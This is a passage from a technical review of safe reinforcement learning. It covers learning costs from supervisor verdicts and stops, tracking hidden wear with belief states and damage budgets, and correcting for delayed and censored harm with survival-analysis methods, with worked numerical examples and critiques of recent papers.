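Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks. In four, a robot had to move quickly without breaking a speed limit. In another four, it had to circle an area without crossing a boundary, and in the last four, it had to run down an avenue between boundaries. Each unsafe step had a true cost of 1, and a run was acceptable if its total cost was at most 25. TraCeS was not given the costs or the limit. The average cost of its final policies was below 25 on all 12 tasks. For a simpler baseline, which was also not given the costs or the limit and was designed to learn them directly, the average was below 25 on five tasks.

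The difference is clearest in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian, listed in the table, is a standard method that penalises cost and adjusts the penalty until the policy meets the cost limit.

| Method | What it knew beforehand | Reward | Cost (limit 25) | Labelled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Costs and limit | 3,008 | 2.1 | None needed |
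| RLSF | Limit | 2,469 | 0.5 | 4,349 |
| Baseline | Neither | 2,624 | 99.7 | 6,000 |
| TraCeS | Neither | 2,373 | 22.4 | 2,749 |

TraCeS used fewer than half as many labelled runs as the baseline and cut the cost from four times the limit to just under it. It earned 21% less reward than PPO-Lagrangian. RLSF did better than TraCeS on both reward and cost, but it used the known limit and about 1,600 more labelled runs.

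These labels were more informative than a verdict on a whole run. In the HalfCheetah experiments, a labelled run of 1,000 steps had a label every 20 steps. TraCeS assumes that a violation is permanent, so those 50 labels identify the block of 20 steps in which the run first went wrong. To provide such labels, a supervisor would need to know roughly when the harm happened. The network had also trained on an existing collection of labelled runs before learning began, although a version without this earlier training still kept HalfCheetah's cost at 22.9.

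Low and colleagues also tried labelling each run only once, at its end, for 5,000 runs on each of four tasks. On HalfCheetah, the average cost rose to 50.8, twice the limit, and varied widely between repetitions. The average cost was slightly over the limit on another task, at 26.6, and well within it on the other two. The evidence for learning from one verdict per run is therefore mixed, even in simulations where every verdict is correct.

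The effect of wrong verdicts varied by task. Low and colleagues flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels on four tasks, each with 1,000 labelled runs. They describe the method as robust to moderate noise, and the results on three of the tasks support that up to 10%. But on Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, the policy's cost rose from 18.0 with clean labels to 33.9 with 5% flipped and 49.0 with 20% flipped. On AntRun, another of the tasks, the policy became more cautious instead, and its reward fell by more than a third with 20% flipped.

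In a small study, a person replaced the script as annotator. For each of three repetitions, the annotator watched 100 HalfCheetah runs and marked those in which the robot fell over within 150 steps. The robot's only goal was to stay up. The same annotator then judged ten new runs per method in each repetition, without knowing which method had produced them. The robot stayed up in 20 of 30 runs with TraCeS, 15 with RLSF and 10 with the baseline. Thirty runs per method are too few to rank the methods with confidence. A fall is also easy to see and happens at a definite moment, so the study tests human labelling, but not of harms that people struggle to label.

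### When a supervisor stops the run

Supervisors often intervene before they would give a verdict. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, modelled when they do so. In their model, the probability of a stop in state s depends on the harm that the supervisor expects from there on:

P(stop) = 1 − exp( −α × E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] )

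The numbers α and γ describe how cautious the supervisor is. If α is 1, the supervisor has a 39% chance of stopping the run when the expected future cost is 0.5, and an 86% chance when it is 2. A stop is therefore evidence about the states ahead of the robot, and the state where it stopped may be harmless.

Poletti and colleagues showed 100 volunteers nine videos of a simulated robot and asked whether and when they would stop it. They plotted the answers for four of the videos, and in three of those, some value of γ gave a stopping time close to the volunteers' median. The fit is loose because the best γ could differ between videos. The experiments on learning from stops used a simulated supervisor that followed the formula exactly.

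A stop also erases evidence. If the supervisor was too cautious, the record will never show that the run would have ended well.

Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, take the simpler view that the stop marks the first unsafe step. Their method, RCI, is for a fixed set of old recordings, with no way to ask the supervisor for more labels. A stopped run has a total cost of 1, and any other run has a total cost of 0. A recurrent network learns to predict this total from the run so far. The cost of a step is the change in the prediction when that step is added.

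Suppose the predictions during a stopped run of four steps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. The successive differences are 0.05, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.30. They add up to 0.90, so RCI adds the missing 0.10 to the last step to make the costs sum to 1. The third step gets the highest cost because the prediction rose most there. If the prediction falls, for example when a car drops back from the one in front, the step gets a negative cost. TraCeS cannot reward a recovery this way because its costs are never below zero.

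Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on highway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a hazardous sphere. Each dataset had 5,000 runs, and an automated evaluator cut every unsafe run at its first violation. They report that RCI reduced violation rates roughly fivefold, without a statistically significant loss of reward. But they repeated each method only a few times, so a real loss could easily fail to reach significance. For every method, they trained policies with several safety budgets and evaluated the one with the fewest violations. This makes the comparison fair, but a user without reliable violation counts could not choose a budget that way.

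On the driving task, they also moved the stop label by up to 15 steps in either direction and, in a separate test, flipped the verdicts on 20% of the runs. Violations rose less with RCI than with a method that left the whole cost on the last step or one that used a classifier to score risky steps. A network that spreads the cost along a run is less affected when the final label is a few steps out of place.

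### Whether moving the cost changes the best policy

Gelo and colleagues say that RCI leaves the best policy unchanged. Their proof is that the new costs of each run add up to the old total, so every policy keeps the same expected cost and the same policies satisfy the limit. This is correct for an undiscounted sum. But their definition of a CMDP and the training target of the algorithm they use both discount later costs, and under discounting, a cost counts for more when it moves to an earlier step.

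Suppose γ is 0.99 and a supervisor stops a run at step 100. If the whole cost of 1 falls on the last step, the discounted cost is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. If RCI moves half of the cost to step 50, the discounted cost rises to 0.486. With a limit of 0.1 on the average discounted cost, up to 27% of a policy's runs could end like this under the original costs, but only 21% under the new ones. A policy with a rate of 25% would therefore no longer be allowed, and if it was the best policy under the original costs, a different policy would now be best.

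Rearranging the sum shows which way the change goes. If T is the last step, C is the run's true total and Ĉₜ is the prediction after step t, then:

discounted RCI cost = γᵀ C + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Ĉₜ, summed over the steps before T

The term γᵀ C is the discounted cost before RCI moves any cost between steps. The rest of the expression cannot be negative as long as the network never predicts a negative total, so RCI can make a discounted limit stricter but not looser. Even an acceptable run can end up with a positive discounted cost. For example, if the prediction rises by 0.6 at step 20 and falls back at step 30, the two changes cancel in a plain sum but leave about 0.05 after discounting.

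So the claim fails for the discounted problem, but the error is on the side of safety and partly offsets the low weight that discounting gives to late violations. A designer should not expect a budget chosen for the original labels to have the same effect after redistribution.

### Choosing whole runs instead of blaming steps

A learner can avoid working out which steps caused harm by imitating only the runs that look safe. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) trains a network on pairs of short clips, where the only label says which clip in the pair is safer. The network scores every state, and a run's score is the average over its states. The method keeps the runs that score above a threshold and trains a policy to copy them.

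Haroon and Fleming set the threshold using yes-or-no verdicts on 200 randomly chosen runs. In their main tests, the procedure had at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the runs were unsafe. If no threshold can meet that standard, the procedure certifies nothing and uses a cautious selection instead. It certified a selection on four of 15 tasks. The policies stayed within the cost budget on 12 of the 15, as many as when the learner copied only runs known to be safe.

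The guarantee covers the training runs but not the policy that learns from them, and it allows one run in four to be unsafe, which is lenient. All the labels came from the benchmark's own cost function, so there were no human labelling errors.

Haroon and Fleming also tested weighting each step separately when copying. Even with exact safety values for every step, some of the resulting policies reached costs of 235 and 169 against a budget of 20, so perfect credit assignment was not enough for this kind of learner. They attribute this to the separate weights, which break up the sequence of coordinated actions needed to avoid a hazard. TraCeS and RCI instead use step costs to train a policy under a constraint, so the result does not show that their costs are useless. It does mean that accurate credit assignment and safe behaviour need separate tests.

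### Learning with few or no recorded violations

All of these methods compare good runs with bad ones, but in a hospital or on a public road, people try hard to prevent bad runs, so the records may contain almost none. For example, an operator halts a robot just before it hits a wall. Every recorded state is then safe, including the last one, even though the robot would have hit the wall if the operator hadn't stopped it. A learner that treats all the data as equally safe will copy the approach to the wall.

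*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROCO, a method that gives a language model a written description of the task and the safety rule and has it write a cost function as a program. PROCO instructs the model to make the function more cautious than the rule, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe.

PROCO then checks the program against data. The program must flag all of the recorded unsafe examples it is tested on (up to 100), and the share of safe examples it flags must fall within a set range. If the program fails, PROCO sends the language model a description of the errors, and the model tries again. Several networks also learn from the safe recordings how the world responds to actions. PROCO uses them to simulate short continuations of recorded states, adding random noise to the actions,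 and keeps the continuations that end in a violation. Reachability analysis on the combined recorded and simulated data identifies states from which a violation is unavoidable.

Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods on 17 simulated tasks, after removing all unsafe data from the training sets. They scaled costs so that the highest safe value was 1, and rewards so that the lowest in the dataset was 0 and the highest was 1.

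| Existing method | Safe tasks out of 17, without and with PROCO | Average cost, without and with | Average reward, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2, 8 | 6.99, 1.44 | 0.38, 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1, 12 | 4.96, 0.69 | 0.38, 0.11 |
| FISOR | 0, 15 | 10.70, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.14 |

The gain in safety is large, but so is the loss of reward. FISOR lost 72% of its average reward. On HalfCheetah, CAPS with PROCO had a cost of 0.00 and a reward of 0.00, so it avoided every violation but performed no better than the worst run in the data. Some of the lost reward could be earned only by breaking the rule, but a policy this cautious may be of little use.

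PROCO also needs some examples of violations. A version that skipped the checks against recorded data, including the 100 unsafe examples, had poor safety. Someone must also be able to state the harm in words and compute it from the recorded state. The simulated continuations have to be short because the learned model's errors accumulate, and longer ones made the policies less safe on navigation tasks. They are far too short to show damage that takes months to appear.

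*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) starts from a small set of "non-preferred" runs, which somebody has singled out as bad, such as recordings of drivers going through red lights. The learner also has a large set of mixed runs, which perform the task well but whose safety is unknown and varies. It has no rewards or costs for any of these runs.

OSIL learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each step, such that a non-preferred run usually has a higher discounted total than a mixed one. If the totals are C₁ for a non-preferred run and C₂ for a mixed run, the model's probability that the non-preferred run is worse is:

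exp(C₁) / ( exp(C₁) + exp(C₂) )

With totals of 3 and 1, this is 88%. Training pushes it towards 100% for every pair. Some pairs will be wrong, because a mixed run can be just as dangerous as a non-preferred one, but the ranking only has to hold on average. A second training objective makes the network represent steps from the same short clip similarly. The policy then learns to copy the mixed runs, with a penalty on actions that have a high expected future cost.

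On six simulated tasks, OSIL was about as safe as a method that had the true costs and rewards. As Burnwal and colleagues reduced the number of non-preferred runs from 50 to 5 in one task, safety gradually worsened, though OSIL still did better than the alternatives. The non-preferred runs broke the safety limits by a wide margin, so OSIL still needs some violations to learn from, even if only a few. It also learns only what distinguishes the preferred runs from the non-preferred ones. If every driver in both sets wears out the brakes at the same rate, OSIL cannot learn from the ranking to assign a cost to brake wear.

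### What these methods still assume

TraCeS requires that a violation can never be undone. Low and colleagues list entering a forbidden region, crashing and exceeding a total budget as suitable cases. The product of factors can only fall or stay level, so the method cannot represent a patient whose blood pressure goes out of range and comes back. A supervisor could still label such a run by whether the pressure had ever been out of range, but the learner would then get no credit for restoring it.

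Once the estimated chance of no violation is close to zero, later steps can hardly lower it, so their factors can stay near 1 and their costs near 0 even if they make things worse. The safety critic has the same fault, and here the fault persists even though recording continues after the first failure.

RCI allows estimates to recover, but it assigns costs to whatever predicts a stop, which need not be what causes it. Suppose drivers in the data usually brake hard just before a collision. The network's prediction may jump when the braking starts, and RCI then assigns the cost to the braking, even if it made the collision less severe. A policy trained on those costs could learn to brake less. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies risky situations, not the actions that cause harm. Old recordings alone are often not enough to distinguish predictors from causes, because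 nobody tried the same situation without braking.

The supervisor must also be able to recognise the harm when giving the verdict. If a bearing fails a month after the run that wore it out, an honest supervisor will have accepted that run. TraCeS then learns factors near 1 for the steps that did the damage, and RCI gives them costs that sum to zero.

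## Damage that builds up out of sight

A bearing that fails a month after an accepted run was already accumulating damage during that run. If the learner's state includes a running total of the damage so far, training can penalise each step for the damage it adds, without waiting for the bearing to fail.

### A budget for damage that can be counted

The simplest running total is a count. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, use a damage signal D that equals 1 when something unsafe happens at a step, such as a collision, and 0 otherwise. They allow at most M such events per run:

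P( Σₜ Dₜ ≤ M ) = 1

This budget limits every run, whereas a CMDP limits the average across runs. If an office robot's battery goes flat three times in one run out of ten and never in the others, the robot meets an average limit of 2 but exceeds a budget of M = 2.

The robot's best action can depend on how much of the budget is left, so Castellano and colleagues add that number, K, to the state. K starts at the full budget, M, and falls by 1 with each event. A robot with K = 2 can risk a narrow passage where it might scrape the wall once, but with K = 0 it has to go round. They prove that if any policy can meet the budget, there is a best policy that needs only the current state and K.

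To find the forbidden actions, the learner starts by giving every action in every state a value of 0, which means the action is presumed safe. If an action overspends the budget even once, its value drops permanently to minus infinity. The same happens to any action that leads to a state with no safe options. One bad outcome in 1,000 trials is therefore enough to rule an action out, whereas a safety critic would estimate its risk at 0.1%.

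The learner therefore finds every unsafe action in a finite number of trials on average. Let N be the number of state–action pairs, ρ the smallest non-zero probability of any transition, and L the longest delay, in steps, before damage shows. The average number of trials is at most:

(L + 1) × (N / ρ) × log(N + 1)

For N = 40 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 1,500 trials if damage appears immediately and about 150,000 if it can take 99 steps to appear. The bound is loose, but it grows in proportion to the delay, and the learner may keep trying unsafe actions in the meantime.

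In a simulated room with an obstacle, a robot that had first learned which actions to avoid reached its goal in all 100 test runs. An ordinary learner reached it in 49 after 50,000 practice episodes. The comparison is uneven because the first robot had already trained for two million episodes on what to avoid. The test also used a budget of zero, so the robot never had to manage a partly used budget.

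The method needs a reliable signal for every damage event and some actions that carry no risk. If every action has even a one-in-a-million chance of causing damage and the run never ends, the damage count will eventually exceed any M, so no policy qualifies. Wear is even harder to handle because almost any use causes some, and there are no separate events to count.

### Adding up wear

Engineers add up the wear from repeated loads with Miner's rule. If a part would last Nₖ cycles at stress level k and has gone through nₖ of them, its total damage is:

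D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

The part should fail when D reaches 1. Suppose a tool lasts 1,000 cycles at high stress or 100,000 at low stress. Then 300 high-stress cycles use up 30% of its life and 20,000 low-stress cycles use up another 20%, so half its life is gone. It would last another 500 cycles at high stress or 50,000 at low stress.

A small reduction in stress can greatly extend the tool's life, because N is proportional to stress raised to the power −b. If the high stress in this example is twice the low stress, b is about 6.6, and cutting the stress by 10% doubles the tool's life. Miner's rule assumes that the order of the loads doesn't matter. In real materials it can, so D is only an estimate.

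Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, used Miner's rule to train a robot arm to push a 2-kilogram object or open a door without wearing out its tool. The tools had irregular shapes with weak spots. After each simulated run, finite element analysis, a standard engineering calculation, gave the stress history of every small piece of the tool. They then applied the rule to each piece. If the most damaged piece has damage D after one run, the tool can repeat that run 1/D − 1 more times. For D = 0.001, that is 999 times.

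The learner received a task reward at each step, plus a reward at the end for the tool's remaining life. It received the life reward only if it completed the task, because an unused tool doesn't wear out. Wu and colleagues couldn't know in advance what counted as a long life for each tool, so they scaled this reward using the 500 most recent successful runs. They also shared it with earlier steps, giving less to steps further from the end of the run. Even steps where the tool touched nothing got credit, although the stress history would have shown which moments did the damage.

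In the simulated object-moving task, tools lasted 1.3 to 8.0 times as long as they did with a learner that had only the task reward. The introduction gives 12.5 as the highest gain, but none of the paper's results exceed 8.0. Wu and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm until the tools broke, with three trials for each combination. They had cut small notches in the tools to make them break sooner.

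| Task and tool | Uses before breaking, task reward only | Uses before breaking, with life reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an object, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Moving an object, tool 2 | 281 | Over 900 |
| Opening a door, tool 1 | 611 | Over 1,900 |
| Opening a door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

Where the table says "over", the team stopped the test before the tool broke.

Wu and colleagues also trained a policy to minimise the torque at the end of the arm, which a robot can measure directly. This policy protected the tools less well, because a light push on a thin section can stress a tool more than a firm push on a thick one.

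The life reward also doesn't account for how damage builds up across runs. Suppose a tool has two equally good contact points, and each use takes 0.001 of the life of the piece under load. A robot that always uses the same point gets 1,000 uses, while one that alternates gets 2,000. Both earn the same reward because Wu and colleagues calculate remaining life from one run at a time. The policy has no record of earlier damage either, and a real robot couldn't easily keep one because the method gets its stress figures from simulation.

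### Tracking wear that nobody can see

Without those stress figures, the robot has to infer the wear from indirect signs, using a belief state. Suppose a part is either sound or worn. In each week of use, a sound part has a 5% chance of becoming worn, and a worn part stays worn. A vibration sensor gives a high reading in 70% of weeks if the part is worn and in 10% if it is sound. At the start of the week, there is a 10% chance that the part is worn. The update has two steps:

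- **Allow for new wear.** The chance rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145.
- **Take in the reading.** After a high reading, it becomes (0.145 × 0.7) / (0.145 × 0.7 + 0.855 × 0.1), or 54%. After a normal reading, it falls to 5%.

A second high reading a week later would raise the chance from 54% to 90%. Over a long series of normal readings, the chance settles at about 2.6% rather than zero, because wear can begin in any week.

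The general formula does the same for any number of hidden states:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, and b′(s′) is the new probability of state s′. The sum allows for new wear after action a, and O is the probability of observation o in state s′. Dividing by the overall probability of that observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

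### Operating, inspecting or repairing

A belief is useful because it can determine what to do next. Suppose that running a worn part for another week costs 20 on average in breakdowns, replacing a part costs 6, and inspecting it costs 1. Inspection always reveals the part's condition, so the operator then replaces it only if it is worn. If p is the chance that the part is worn, the expected cost is 20p for running it, 1 + 6p for inspecting it first, and 6 for replacing it immediately.

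| Chance that the part is worn | Operate | Inspect first | Replace now | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.3 | 6.0 | Operate |
| 54% | 10.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 | Inspect |
| 90% | 18.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | Replace |

Inspection is the cheapest choice when p is between about 7% and 83%. Outside that range, the result is so unlikely to change the decision that inspection isn't worth the fee.

This example looks only one week ahead. A partially observed decision process also counts the value of the belief that each action leads to:

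V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | a, b) V(b′) ]

R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, and the sum averages over what the operator might observe next. For example, replacing a part now also makes a breakdown less likely in later weeks.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Process Framework for Operating Condition Optimization*, built such a model from vibration recordings of bearings. It has five hidden working states and a failure state that the operator can observe. In each cycle, the operator either runs the machine at one of three speeds, which earns 1.2, 1.3 or 1.5, or replaces the bearing, which costs 6. A breakdown costs 25. The sensors supply a reading in every cycle, so the model has no separate inspection action.

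Xu and colleagues constrained their model so that wear could never decrease. In a standard model fitted without this rule, bearings appeared to recover about ten times per recording. With the rule in place, they ran 500 simulations of 50,000 cycles. The resulting policy earned an average of 14,617, compared with 11,127 for the best policy that kept to one speed. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from tracking hidden wear, because the new policy could also change speed.

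The policy ran new bearings slowly and worn ones fast. In the fitted model, a bearing in the fourth state had a 92% chance per cycle of getting worse at the lowest speed and a 46% chance at the highest. Factories shouldn't copy this policy, because the slowest bearings in the recordings also carried the heaviest load, so the data can't separate the effects of speed and load. Xu and colleagues also note that the fourth state matched vibration from both early and late in the recordings. The hidden states are patterns in vibration and may not correspond to stages of physical wear.

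### Estimating damage from a robot's movements

A robot can find some kinds of damage by comparing its commands with the movements that follow. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) gives each joint a health value between 0 and 1 and multiplies its commands by that value, so a joint with a health of 0.6 delivers 6 when it receives a command of 10. A neural network called HealthNet estimates every joint's health from the last ten observations and commands, and the controller uses these estimates to shift effort towards healthier joints.

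HealthNet still learns from labels, but they give an amount of damage instead of marking a failure. The simulator sets each joint's health, so the correct value is available in training, and HealthNet learns by minimising the squared error of its estimates. A real robot provides no such values, so the method relies on real joints weakening in much the same way as simulated ones.

Zhang and colleagues compared their controller with an ordinary one and with one that had practised on damaged joints but had no health estimates.

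| Simulated task | Ordinary controller | Practice with damage only | With health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot on flat ground (return) | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Four-legged robot on flat ground (return) | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Arm stacking cubes (success rate) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Practice with damage helped the controller much less than information about which joints were weak. The controller with health estimates beat the ordinary one in 82% to 94% of the damage conditions, depending on the robot. All these results come from simulation.

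The simulator draws the damage at random and usually keeps it fixed for a whole run, so the robot's actions never cause any. The controller therefore learns to work around damage but not to prevent it. HealthNet also outputs one number per joint instead of a probability distribution. An estimate of 0.5 could mean that the joint is certainly at half strength, or that it is equally likely to be nearly healthy or nearly dead. A joint that receives no command also provides no information about its health, because a command of zero multiplied by any health value is zero.

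### Faults that only a test reveals

Some parts can fail without anyone noticing because they go unused for years. A sprinkler valve, for example, can be stuck shut, and ten years without a fire are no evidence that it works. Reliability engineers call this a dormant fault and check for it with regular tests.

Suppose faults appear at a constant rate λ, and a test at the end of every interval τ finds and repairs any fault. The average unavailability, meaning the share of time that the valve would not work, is:

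1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ) ≈ λτ / 2

The approximation on the right works when λτ is small. A fault is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests, so on average it lasts half the interval. If a valve develops a fault once in 50 years on average, λ is 0.02 per year, and a yearly test gives an average unavailability of 1%.

This is a belief update with no observations between tests. The chance of a fault rises from zero after each test to about 2% just before the next. If a test can find only some kinds of fault, the rest keep building up. Suppose the yearly test can detect 60% of faults, and the others remain until an overhaul every ten years. The average unavailability is then 0.02 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10) / 2, or 4.6%, most of it from faults that the yearly test cannot detect.

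Testing more often helps only up to a point. If each test takes the valve out of service for a time h, the total unavailability is about λτ/2 + h/τ, which is lowest when τ = √(2h/λ). For a four-hour test of this valve, the best interval is about 78 days.

Finding a fault also leaves a credit assignment problem. If the yearly test finds the valve stuck, the fault could have appeared at any time since the last test, so a learner can't tell which action caused it. Some tests also cause damage. For example, starting an emergency generator every month checks that it works, but each start adds wear.

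### When finding out causes the wear

Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, studies an extreme case, in which a body can learn how fast it wears out only by wearing out. (Nociception is the sensing of damage that underlies pain.) If M is the body's remaining integrity, then after each period of work:

new M = M − d / κ

The load d depends on the work and on how worn the body already is. The wear resistance κ differs between bodies, stays fixed for life, and is unknown. A body with twice the resistance loses half as much integrity from the same load.

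Before any work, a weak body and a strong one are identical. After the same work, their integrity differs by:

M(κ₁) − M(κ₂) = (1/κ₂ − 1/κ₁) × total load

Suppose a strong body has a resistance of 2, a weak body has a resistance of 1, and readings of integrity have a typical error of 0.1. After a total load of 0.1, the strong body has lost 0.05 and the weak one 0.10, a gap too small to detect. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of recognising the weak body needs a total load of about 0.5, by which point the weak body has lost half its integrity. In general, a body can learn its resistance only by using up integrity that the knowledge would have helped it protect (Maass, Proposition 2).

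The proof subtracts one body's wear from the other's, which is exact if the load doesn't depend on existing wear. In Maass's model the load does depend on it, and the proof leaves that effect out, so the formula is an approximation that works best while wear is small. If worn tissue wears faster, the two bodies' wear diverges sooner than the formula predicts.

The proof also sets the required wear by comparing the gap with the error of a single reading. If a body could take 100 independent readings at the same level of wear, their average would have a tenth of the error, and a tenth of the wear would be enough. So the proof shows that learning requires some wear but can greatly overstate how much.

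Maass's own measurements also show that how well resistance can be estimated depends heavily on the sensor. In simulated knees, a signal without noise or individual differences in sensitivity accounted for 63% of the variation in resistance at age 20 and 75% at age 40. With realistic noise and differences in sensitivity, the full set of observations accounted for at most 4%. Maass accepts that a finer signal would make it possible to estimate resistance again.

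A body that can't estimate its resistance can still remember which work hurt. Maass tested this on 2,000 simulated knees of floor layers who start work at 16 and stop by 65. Each worker chooses a mix of eight kinds of working day, and the best-paid kind wears down the knee. The worker feels a signal only for the work being done. This signal rises with load and existing wear, and the worker keeps its total below a ceiling. The career ends when no mix can yield half of a healthy worker's output.

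| Strategy | Working life ends at age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Signal, but no memory beyond the latest reading | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Signal and memory | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Sparing the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

The signal without memory adds about one year to a career, and memory adds more than three. The signal for a kind of work disappears when the worker gives that work up. Without memory, the work then seems harmless, and the simulated worker returns to it 6.6 times in a working life, whereas a worker with memory never returns. Signal and memory together lengthened the careers of 69% of the knees and shortened none, although 23% produced less over the whole career.

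Sparing the knee from the first day gives the longest working life, but the worker would have to know in advance which work is gentlest. That knowledge can come from other bodies. Maass trained a policy across many simulated knees without any signal, and it reached age 59.2. Adding the signal and memory to that training raised the age only to 59.9 and slightly reduced output. A designer with records from many similar machines may therefore gain little from having each machine sense its own wear.

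Memory doesn't always help. In Maass's simulation of a care robot that lifts patients, the signal alone extended the robot's certified service from 51 months to more than 320, and adding memory shortened it by 34 months. This robot could work out how much damage each activity did from its motor readings, so it didn't need to remember past activities.

These are all simulations, though Maass based the knee's wear rate on published measurements of cartilage loss. The result also depends on what the workers are free to choose. When Maass added a work rule that capped kneeling for everyone, the signal and memory shortened average working life by one year, and 44% of the knees had a shorter working life. Maass concludes that workers don't need this kind of sensing where a rule already limits exposure.

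## Harm that appears after the feedback has been given

Some damage can be found early because it produces signs, as when a worn bearing vibrates or a worn knee hurts. The cancers linked to DES produced no such sign for years after the drug was prescribed. When harm takes that long to appear, a learner has to rely on feedback that people gave beforehand. A lack of negative feedback can then mean either that the action was safe or that the harm has not appeared yet.

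### Hazard rates and censoring

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens. It describes delay with a hazard rate, which is the rate at which harm appears among people who have not yet suffered it.

Suppose 10% of a service's users will eventually suffer a certain harm, and the time until it appears is exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 months. The hazard is then constant at 1/12 per month, so a user in that 10% who has not yet suffered the harm has about an 8% chance of suffering it in the next month, no matter how much time has already passed.

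If the operator follows every user for 3 months, the share of eventual cases that appear in that time is:

1 − e^(−3/12) ≈ 0.22

The data then show harm in 2.2% of users instead of 10%. All the other records are censored, and about 8% of them belong to users who will suffer the harm later. A learner that counts "no harm yet" as "no harm" estimates the risk at less than a quarter of its true value.

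The hazard among all users can also mislead. Although the service has not become any safer, the hazard falls from 0.83% per month to 0.33% after a year because many of the vulnerable users have already suffered the harm by then.

A safety critic underestimates risk when harm appears after the feedback has been given, just as it does when people miss failures. With delayed harm, though, older records can show what share of the cases is still missing.

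### Correcting for short follow-up

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool of survival analysis, counts each user for as long as they have been observed. Suppose 1,000 users joined six months ago and another 1,000 joined three months ago. In their first three months, 44 of the 2,000 suffer the harm, or 2.2%. Only the older group has reached months four to six, when 17 of its remaining 978 users suffer the harm, or 1.7%. The chance of getting through all six months unharmed is 0.978 × 0.983, so the estimated risk is 3.9%. Dividing all 61 cases by all 2,000 users would give 3.1%, which is too low.

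The estimate stops at six months because nobody has a longer record. Extending it requires an assumption about when the remaining cases will appear. *Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) bases this timing on older groups. It calculates a group's maturity, the share of its cases that should have appeared by now, and uses it to correct the labels. In the example, maturity is 22%, so dividing the observed rate of 2.2% by 0.22 gives the true rate of 10%.

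One study used mortgages, where defaults can take years to appear. For each year from 2006 to 2018, classifiers trained on the data available at the end of that year predicted the default rate, usually over seven years, for loans from the six most recent years.

| Labels used in training | Typical error, 2006–2012 | Typical error, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults so far, with all other loans counted as safe | 66% | 59% |
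| Only loans old enough to have a final outcome | 78% | 116% |
| Defaults so far, corrected for maturity | 49% | 26% |
| True outcomes, unknown at the time | 3% | 3% |

The correction helped much less around the 2008 housing crisis, when default rates changed tenfold and older loans were a poor guide to newer ones. In a later preregistered test, it cut the error by 73% on small-business loans and 91% on US federal civil cases.

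More data can increase the error caused by uncorrected labels. Some systems decide how much old data to keep by checking whether it agrees with recent data. With uncorrected labels, old and recent data disagree even when nothing has changed, because older groups have had longer to show harm. Yin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, common rules of this kind keep only the newest group, whose labels are the least complete. On the mortgage data, the error of one such rule rose to 90% as the sample grew.

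Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, simulated a task in which one kind of outcome took longer to appear than the other. Counting the censored cases (those whose outcome had not yet appeared) as negative left the classifier's error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the best achievable, even with 6,400 examples. Discarding them did about as badly, because the outcomes that appeared early were not typical. Methods that modelled the delay removed almost all of the excess error.

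### What these corrections cannot recover

Maturity correction fails if the delay before harm appears changes. Suppose the mean delay drops from 12 months to 6 while the eventual risk stays at 10%. After three months, 3.9% of users have suffered the harm, and a correction based on the old delay gives an eventual risk of 18%. Early cases in a new group provide little information about how quickly harm appears in that group. In an example from Yin and colleagues, with two years of data on a seven-year outcome, an analyst who didn't know how quickly the outcome appeared would need 58 times as much data to match the precision of one who did. Without any assumption about timing, three-month data from the original 12-month case would fit every eventual risk from 2.2% to 100%.

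The correction also can't account for harm that nobody records. If half of the harmed users never report it, the three-month figure is 1.1% and the corrected figure is 5%. Comparing these figures with those from older groups won't expose the gap, because the older records have it too.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator also assumes that people drop out of the data for reasons unrelated to the harm. If many vulnerable users cancel the service as they start to feel worse, before anyone records the harm, the estimator gives them the same future risk as the users who stayed, and so underestimates how many people are harmed.

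A decision-maker's own choices can determine which outcomes go unseen. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) studies a learner that observes demand only up to a threshold that depends on its own forecast. A naive learner that starts with a correct forecast will still lower it, because the highest values are missing from its data. This lowers the threshold, which hides more of the high values. A safety team that reduces monitoring wherever it has recorded little harm could similarly underestimate harm, because reduced monitoring leaves more of it unrecorded.

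### Early measures that stand in for late outcomes

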